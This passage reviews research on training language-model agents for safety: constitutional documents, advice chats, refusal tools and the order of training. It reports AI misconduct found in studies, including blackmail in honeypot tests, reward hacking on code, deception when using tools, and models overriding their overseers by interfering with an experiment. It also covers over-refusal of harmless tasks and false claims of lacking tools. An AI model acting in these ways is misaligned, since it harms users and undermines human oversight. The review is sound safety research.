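The absence of tools most likely explains only part of the gap. Claude 4's training may also have lacked examples of how to think when a goal conflicts with a rule, which chat data can supply. Tool definitions might then help the model apply what it learned to another format. The near-copies fit this explanation, since training on good actions in a closely matching scenario did little until the responses also explained the model's values. Agent-like data isn't necessarily safer. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* found that training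 Llama 3.3 70B on harmless synthetic tool runs raised its rate of leaking from 4.6% to 15.5%.

The two experiments are hard to compare because one measured misconduct after supervised training and the other measured the speed of improvement during reinforcement learning. No experiment in the study varied the quality of the reasoning and the presence of tools separately on the same requests.

The result may also not apply to harmful requests from users. Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding tools can lower refusal rates for these requests by tens of percentage points, and Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether advice data closes that gap.

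#### The same approach at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) is the closest replication outside Anthropic. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on similar single-turn advice conversations, without tool calls, and tested it in four unfamiliar settings. Two tests involved tools, and one of these was a version of the agentic misalignment evaluation. The other two were long conversations with someone suffering from delusions and a five-turn attempt to make the model violate its intended traits. Training on the chat data improved results on all four tests, by amounts the team describes as "mild-to-significant".

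The team also found that training without tool calls sometimes made the model worse at using tools. This could make such results look better than they are, because a model that can't use a tool may invent a reason for not using it, which looks like a refusal. Mixing in the model's ordinary training data reduced this problem. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a test of tool skill after the advice training. In their published example, though, the trained model doesn't seem to be covering for a lack of skill. It considers five options, rejects blackmail on ethical grounds and decides to accept its replacement.

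Patterns across the data can also cause problems even when every example is reasonable. Google DeepMind included many conversations in its training data in which the model asked for clarification, and the trained model then asked for clarification even when someone asked "What is 1+1?".

OpenAI used reinforcement learning and reached a similar conclusion about chat training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a standard training mix with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model trained on the standard mix with the same amount of computing power, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was also less deceptive when using tools,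 although the researchers hadn't explicitly trained it to behave well with them.

In another version, all the new conversations were about health. The model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks still rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The other 95% of the training was standard in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show that chat data alone would be enough.

Chat training seems to carry over less well when agent training rewards the opposite behaviour. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for cheating on code, they also tried devoting about a quarter of each training step to single-turn questions, including some about not gaming a metric, and rewarded answers that followed the constitution. The models cheated on new coding tasks as much as they did without these questions. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat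 in environments that encourage it.

### Teaching the constitution through documents

Training on the advice data teaches the model values through examples. Kutasov and colleagues also taught it the constitution itself through synthetic document fine-tuning, using blog posts, papers, podcast transcripts and stories. They then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training so that it would respond as an assistant.

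To compare formats, Anthropic turned each set of documents into chats. For every document, Claude wrote a question that the document could answer, and a lightly rephrased version of the text became the assistant's reply. Models trained on the documents recalled more facts about the constitution than models trained on the chats and made up fewer, but did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

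The researchers suggest that models get used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, while chat mostly teaches them how to use what they know. A model trained on chat about an unfamiliar constitution might learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about it. The study compares the two formats on knowledge but doesn't compare blackmail rates for the same material in each, so it provides no evidence that documents are better than chat at preventing misconduct.

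A model can know the constitution without reliably following it. Experimental models with better factual recall also gave better answers about values and blackmailed less, but training on more documents could have improved all three separately. The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind's first models trained on documents could describe the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

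#### Stories about well-behaved AI

If a model misbehaves because it was trained on many stories about bad AI, training it on stories about good AI should help. Kutasov and colleagues used a base model to write fiction about AI characters that follow the constitution. The stories were not aimed at blackmail or similar dilemmas, but training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misconduct in the honeypots.

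A later set of about 12,000 stories emphasized what the researchers call good mental health, such as setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. The narration described a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

A large mixture of constitutional documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That is still high, and it isn't comparable with the 1% from the advice data because the experiments used different starting models and measures. The researchers expect more documents to lower the rate further, since gains continued up to 350 million tokens. They don't know which features of the stories matter, and any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

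*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises an objection to this approach. Models are good at recognizing where a text came from, so they might realize the stories are fabricated and come to distrust the company that made them. The post presents this as speculation, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

### Do the improvements last?

Developers usually follow document training with a lot of reinforcement learning, which could undo its effects. To test whether it does, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four Haiku-sized models. One received only generic chat and agent training, and a second was trained on the constitutional documents first. The other two were trained on the documents and then on carefully written chat data, either about avoiding harm or about the model's own values.

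All four models then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Those that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout, and the training added to the improvement from the documents. But this was a fairly easy test because the rewards favoured the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose good actions. It trained a second copy on documents about AI behaving badly and a third on neither set. OpenAI then used rewards to train all three to reason about mathematics, code and related questions, with no safety training.

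The models still differed on multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, but their average scores on agent tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples in the blackmail test, but worse on one other test.

The amount of data can't easily explain why OpenAI's results were weaker than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's largest document sets were about the same size. But OpenAI's documents described AI systems in particular dilemmas, while Anthropic's also explained a whole set of values and the reasons for them. OpenAI's documents came from *Alignment pretraining*, an earlier study by Tice and colleagues. One reader suspected that much of that study's effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions, and OpenAI's results are consistent with this.

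#### A few conflicting examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how easily later training can override what models learn from documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained models on documents about a charter of fair rules for choosing crews. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 chat examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time.

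When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put profit first, this rate fell to 13%. The documents had contained 190 million tokens. In chat, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

The documents also had limited success in teaching rules that the later examples didn't show. For two such rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of compliance from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these rules without showing an AI applying them. In another model, switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning without reasoning cut the benefit of the documents from 34 percentage points to 8.

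These results are about invented rules for assigning ships, which may be easier to override than a model's broader values. Baines and colleagues also used public methods, and they expect leading companies to have better ones. Still, a company's real training data is likely to contain some examples that conflict with its constitution. Anthropic's persistence experiment didn't test how many such examples a model can tolerate.

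### Limits of the honeypot scores

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few scenarios, worked mainly with Sonnet and Haiku models, and relied on Anthropic's own training systems. They also can't fully explain their results. For example, they don't know why reinforcement learning improved the model's recall of the constitution but not its scores on open-ended questions about values.

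The original scenarios have also become less useful as tests because developers have known about them since 2025. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran versions of the blackmail and espionage scenarios 48 times, on models from several companies, and found no harmful actions. It argues that the scenarios have been public long enough for current training to cover them, and that researchers need harder, less familiar ones.

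Lynch and colleagues wrote such scenarios in their 2026 follow-up. Anthropic had used the new training methods for every released model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and these models scored almost perfectly on the old tests. When they objected to an experiment on another AI, however, Opus 4.5 openly interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.7 in 2. Open interference is better than secret sabotage, but it still overrides the people in charge. Training that emphasizes ethical reasoning might encourage some of this behaviour if a model gives its own moral judgement too much weight. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on advice data with different amounts of emphasis on leaving decisions to people, then comparing how often each copy interferes.

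## Safety data for tool use: what to include and what it costs

In Anthropic's experiment with added tool definitions, the model never had to use the tools. Other researchers have trained models on full trajectories, in which the model calls tools, reads the results and decides at each step whether to continue. Such data can teach a model to stop partway through a task, which a chat refusal never requires, but it can also teach the model to stop when it shouldn't.

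### Refusal as one of the tools

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a training method from Microsoft Research that gives an agent an explicit way to stop. The agent works in a loop. It makes a plan, then decides whether the step needs a written safety check, which considers possible harm, permissions, irreversible effects and anything suspicious in the latest tool result. It then calls a tool, gives its final answer or calls a refusal tool, which ends the run and records a reason. Making refusal a tool call may help an agent stop, as the escalation call may have done in Matter's experiment.

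The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some are harmful, some are harmless, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. The model attempts each task four times. A judge model, GPT-4o, then compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one or declares a tie. The reward for trajectory $\tau_i$ is

$$R(\tau_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}P(\tau_i,\tau_j),$$

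where $P$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Training makes trajectories with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Two further terms reward correct formatting and penalize long turns.

A judge that labelled each of the four attempts "appropriate" or "inappropriate" separately would often give them all the same label, and the model would learn nothing from that task. Comparing attempts in pairs can still separate two acceptable ones, for instance when only one bases its answer on the tool results. But the reward is purely relative. The six comparisons always yield six points in total, so the least bad of four harmful attempts can score as high as the best of four good ones.

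The table shows results, in percent, before and after training. The first two columns cover AgentHarm and the last two cover Agent Security Bench. Neither benchmark was used in training.

| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Refused harmless tasks | Obeyed malicious instructions in tool results | Completed harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 40 → 33 | 90 → 84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 46 → 43 | 44 → 85 |
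| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 28 → 39 | 78 → 91 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98 → 98 | 34 → 39 | 30 → 18 | 84 → 79 |

The training didn't make every model more cautious. Phi-4, which had refused 43% of harmless tasks, became more useful but less safe. Qwen3-4B mainly got better at finishing tasks. Qwen2.5 gained the most in safety, and its harm score on AgentHarm fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Six more training runs of Qwen2.5 gave refusal rates from 75% to 94%, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Qwen2.5's lower completion rate is probably due to chance too, since the other six runs averaged 92% completion.

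Some of the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which tests whether agents leak private information. Qwen2.5's leak rate fell from 32% to 26%, and the model became slightly more helpful. Phi-4's leak rate fell from 38% to 32%, but mostly because the model became less helpful. Among its helpful responses, the rate barely changed (42% to 41%).

Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 with the refusal tool but without the separate safety check. That version refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the full method. It also refused fewer harmless tasks (7% compared with 15%), so the check may work partly by making the model more cautious in general. Qwen3-4B, which already reasons at length before acting, used the check on 0.1% of turns after training.

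GPT-4o and GPT-5 received the loop and the refusal tool without any training. Their measured refusal rates on harmful tasks rose from zero to over 90%, but they also refused 19% and 24% of harmless tasks, respectively. The starting figure of zero is doubtful, because GPT-5 had a harm score of only 0.11 while apparently refusing nothing, and AgentHarm reports that GPT-4o refused 48.9% of harmful tasks. The measure probably missed refusals written in ordinary prose. GPT-4o's harm score is better evidence, and it fell from 0.31 to 0.07.

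The study has no comparison model trained on the same tasks in chat format, so it doesn't show how much the tool format of the data contributed.

### Harm that appears after the first call

Sometimes the user's request is harmless but a tool returns harmful content. In *ToolSafety*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 14,290 examples that all end in a safe response. In 5,668 of them, the user asks for something harmful. In another 4,311, a harmless request leads a tool to return harmful content, such as hate speech in a scanned image. The remaining 4,311 are similar but involve two to five tool calls, with the harmful content in the last result.

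The researchers fine-tuned two models on this set and 200,000 ordinary tool-use examples. The table compares these models' refusal rates, in percent, with those of models trained on no safety data or on ToolAlign, an earlier set about a quarter the size.

| Model and safety data | Harmful request | Harmful result, single call | Harmful result, several calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 75 | 0 | 1 |
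| Llama-3.1-8B, ToolAlign | 82 | 33 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToolSafety | 95 | 93 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 76 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolAlign | 98 | 56 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolSafety | 100 | 82 | 97 |

Without safety data, both models refused about three-quarters of openly harmful requests but almost nothing when the harm came from a tool. ToolAlign helped much less in long runs than with direct requests. This supports the coverage explanation, although ToolSafety is also larger and more varied than ToolAlign. Training on ToolSafety without its multi-step examples would have been a cleaner test.

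Refusal is debatable in some of these cases. In one training example, a user wants the text of an image for review and editing, and the model refuses to share it because the text is prejudiced against immigrants. An editor or moderator may need that text. Examples like this could encourage the same over-refusal that harmful retrieved passages cause.

Low competence also makes the trained models look safer. After training on ToolSafety, Llama refused 76% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks. The researchers read the remaining cases and found that the model had failed to pass the right information to the right tools in 62% of them. They also report that safety carried over to unfamiliar tools, but they give no separate refusal rate for the roughly ten of AgentHarm's 75 tools that had no close counterpart in the training data.

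Full tool trajectories may not always be necessary. Neither Anthropic's advice data nor the pilot in *Before Retrieval Begins* included any. In the pilot, harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and all three still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. But Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling it for harmless requests. The paper proposes comparing training on written refusals, on the call decision, and on both, with the same amount of training for each.

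### Order and mixture

Developers also train agents to be helpful, which could undo the agents' safety training. Plaut tested this on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. A judge model scores each trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness separately. In one task, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying what the new dose should be. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg before safety training and asked for the dose afterward.

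Plaut trained four open models with DPO on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. Some training pairs favoured the safer trajectory and others the more helpful one. If $S$ is the safety score after a given sequence of training, the share of the safety gain that survives later helpfulness training is

$$\frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness})-S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only})-S(\text{helpfulness only})}.$$

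The average was 84%. In the reverse order, only about 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived.

This seems to conflict with Baines and colleagues' finding that a few conflicting examples can override what a model learned from documents. But in Plaut's data, helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated ($R^2=0.01$), so the helpfulness training didn't consistently reward unsafe behaviour. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak.

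Models still became less helpful as they became safer. Across all the training sequences, changes in safety and helpfulness lay close to a single falling line ($R^2=0.77$, so the line accounts for 77% of the variation). The order of training mostly determined where on the line a model ended up. Training on safety last produced safe but unhelpful agents, while training on helpfulness last made agents slightly more helpful but slightly less safe. Training on both at once led to another point on the same line, even though the data included trajectories that were both safe and helpful.

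How Plaut selected the pairs may explain this. An agent that gathers information and then acts safely typically scores 3 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and a reckless success scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. The careful success and the refusal tie in the safety data, so that data doesn't teach the model to prefer the careful success.

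For joint training, Plaut averaged the two scores and kept only pairs that were at least 2 points apart. A careful success averages 3, a refusal 1.5 and a reckless success at most 2. With these typical scores, the rule excludes both of the comparisons that would teach a model to be careful and helpful at once:

$$3-1.5=1.5<2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3-2=1<2.$$

Plaut notes that the joint dataset was much smaller than the others and may have been insufficient. It could matter just as much that the data lacked certain comparisons. For legitimate tasks, a better mixture would include pairs in which careful success is preferred to refusal and pairs in which it is preferred to reckless success. Without them, changing the order or proportions of the training data may only trade safety against helpfulness.

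### Refusals learned from ordinary tool data

The refusals in ordinary tool-use data can make a small model refuse far too broadly. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 21,000 examples, roughly 15,000 from three public datasets and the rest from a simulated office. The model then completed 99.4% of new office tasks. But on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, it answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling a tool, while the original model had called one for all 400. In 255 of those answers, the trained model said it had no access to the tool it had just been given.

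The researchers traced this to the training data. About 780 examples from one public dataset, less than 4% of the mixture, contained refusal phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". About 16% of all examples opened without a tool call, and the office data included an arithmetic question answered in prose. The model seems to have learned to respond this way to any request that looked like a calculation. The office tasks did not reveal the problem, because each of them either needed a tool or was plainly off-topic.

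To make a cleaned mixture, Kovalenko and Redchych removed 1,751 public examples with refusal phrases, capped examples that open without a tool call at 5% of each public source, and dropped the arithmetic question. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear which mattered most. They then tried adding two kinds of correct refusal. The table also shows how often the models paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation in 547 shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools.

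| Training data | Simple requests answered without a call (of 400) | Correctly declined when no tool fitted (of 240) | Unconfirmed irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 213 | 7 |
| Raw mixture | 374 | 230 | 37 |
| Cleaned mixture | 0 | 180 | 24 |
| Cleaned, plus tasks with the needed tool missing | 0 | 180 | 42 |
| Cleaned, plus tasks with only unsuitable tools | 0 | 215 | 64 |

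Cleaning the data fixed the false refusals but also removed examples of correct ones, so the model declined less often when no tool fitted. Tasks with a missing tool didn't help, because the benchmark always offers a tool that looks plausible. Adding 1,500 examples where a tool looks plausible but doesn't fit brought correct refusals back to their original level.

However, both additions made the model less likely to ask before taking an irreversible action, apparently because they trained it to choose between calling a tool and declining. The missing-tool examples had a more extreme effect on Falcon3-3B, whose calls per shopping task fell from 6.20 to 0.01. All the models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may not overgeneralize so easily.

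Penalizing the refusal phrases during training made the model refuse too rarely. When this was the only penalty, the model declined just 36% of the requests that no tool fitted. Good examples of refusing, asking and acting seem to work better than penalizing phrases.

More ordinary data can also reduce over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.77% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks when trained on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples. With ten times as much of both, it refused 2.27%, and its harm score fell from 8.61% to 5.01%. The ratio of ordinary to safety examples was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the amount of data, although Xie, Yuan and colleagues base a recommended ratio of about 20 to 1 on this result.

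### One intent in several formats

Matched records could address several of these problems together. In one record, a user wants a colleague's private file in order to embarrass the colleague. In the harmless version, the user wants their own file to check it for mistakes, and everything else is the same.

| Format | Context | Output for the harmful intent | Output for the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
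| Chat | A request to draft a message asking the records office for the file | Decline, with a reason | Write the message |
| Long document | The same request after a long staff handbook that explains how to get files | Decline, with a reason | Write the message, following the handbook |
| Multi-turn | The user mentions the purpose early, moves on to other work, then asks for the message | Decline, referring to the stated purpose | Write the message |
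| Tools | The same purpose, with tools that can fetch and send files | Decline without fetching the file | Fetch the file and send it to the user |
| Tools, harm revealed midway | A request for a file by number; a first lookup shows whose it is and whether they agreed to release it | Stop before opening the file and report what was done | Open the file and finish the task |

The refusals should vary in wording and give the real reason for refusing. A model that has the tool should never learn to claim that it doesn't. As with the training data for long conversations, training should target only the final output, or the last decision in a tool run.

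Each record targets a different failure, so the scoring and the held-out cases differ too.

| Format | Failure to prevent | How to score it | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Reacting to alarming words instead of the purpose | Harmful help in the reply; a usable message for the twin | New purposes and wordings |
| Long document | Treating a harmful request as a reading task | As in chat, after checking that the model found the request | Documents much longer than those in training |
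| Multi-turn | Forgetting the purpose or copying earlier helpful replies | The final reply, judged against the whole conversation | Longer gaps between purpose and request |
| Tools | Refusing in text but making the call, or denying that the tool exists | The log of calls first, then the text | New tools and other formats for their definitions |
| Tools, harm revealed midway | Continuing because the earlier steps were harmless | Forbidden calls after the lookup, and the accuracy of the report | Runs in which the harm appears later |

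The multi-turn record exercises the same skill that OpenAI targeted in training models to remember instructions. The long-document record needs a version with only the relevant page of the handbook, to control for length.

In each format, half of the records end in a refusal, so the format doesn't predict the right output. Ordinary training data can upset that balance. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs in each of two formats, then adds 10,000 ordinary chats and 100,000 ordinary tool tasks. Refusals then make up 8.3% of the chat data but only 1% of the tool data, and the model could learn to treat tools as a cue to cooperate. Developers need to check the balance after mixing the data.

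Safety and usefulness need separate scores. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports task success, unsafe behaviour and over-refusal separately, and counts a failed task as over-refusal only if the trajectory shows that the agent misjudged what was safe or permitted. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) labels harmless runs as safe completions, over-refusals or indeterminate, so a run doesn't count as a success just because nothing bad happened.

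A further score could apply to each pair. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model avoids the harm in pair $i$, and $b_i$ be 1 if it completes the harmless twin. Over $n$ pairs, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,b_i.$$

A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that helps with everything. For tool records, researchers should also report what share of the calls were unsafe. Gupta and colleagues tried three ways of strengthening refusal inside a model. With each, at least half of the calls were still unsafe unless the model called a tool on a tenth of prompts or fewer. Reporting only the fall in unsafe calls would make the remaining calls look much safer than they are.

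Researchers could test whether a format needs its own data by leaving it out of training. One copy of a model would train on the chat, document and multi-turn records, and another on all five formats with the same total number of records. If both did equally well with tools, the tool records would be unnecessary. Repeating this for each format would show which ones need their own data. Each copy would need several training runs because MOSAIC's results varied so much. Researchers should also keep some combinations out of training in every version, such as a long document that a tool returns late in a conversation, because deployed agents will always meet combinations that their training data lacks.
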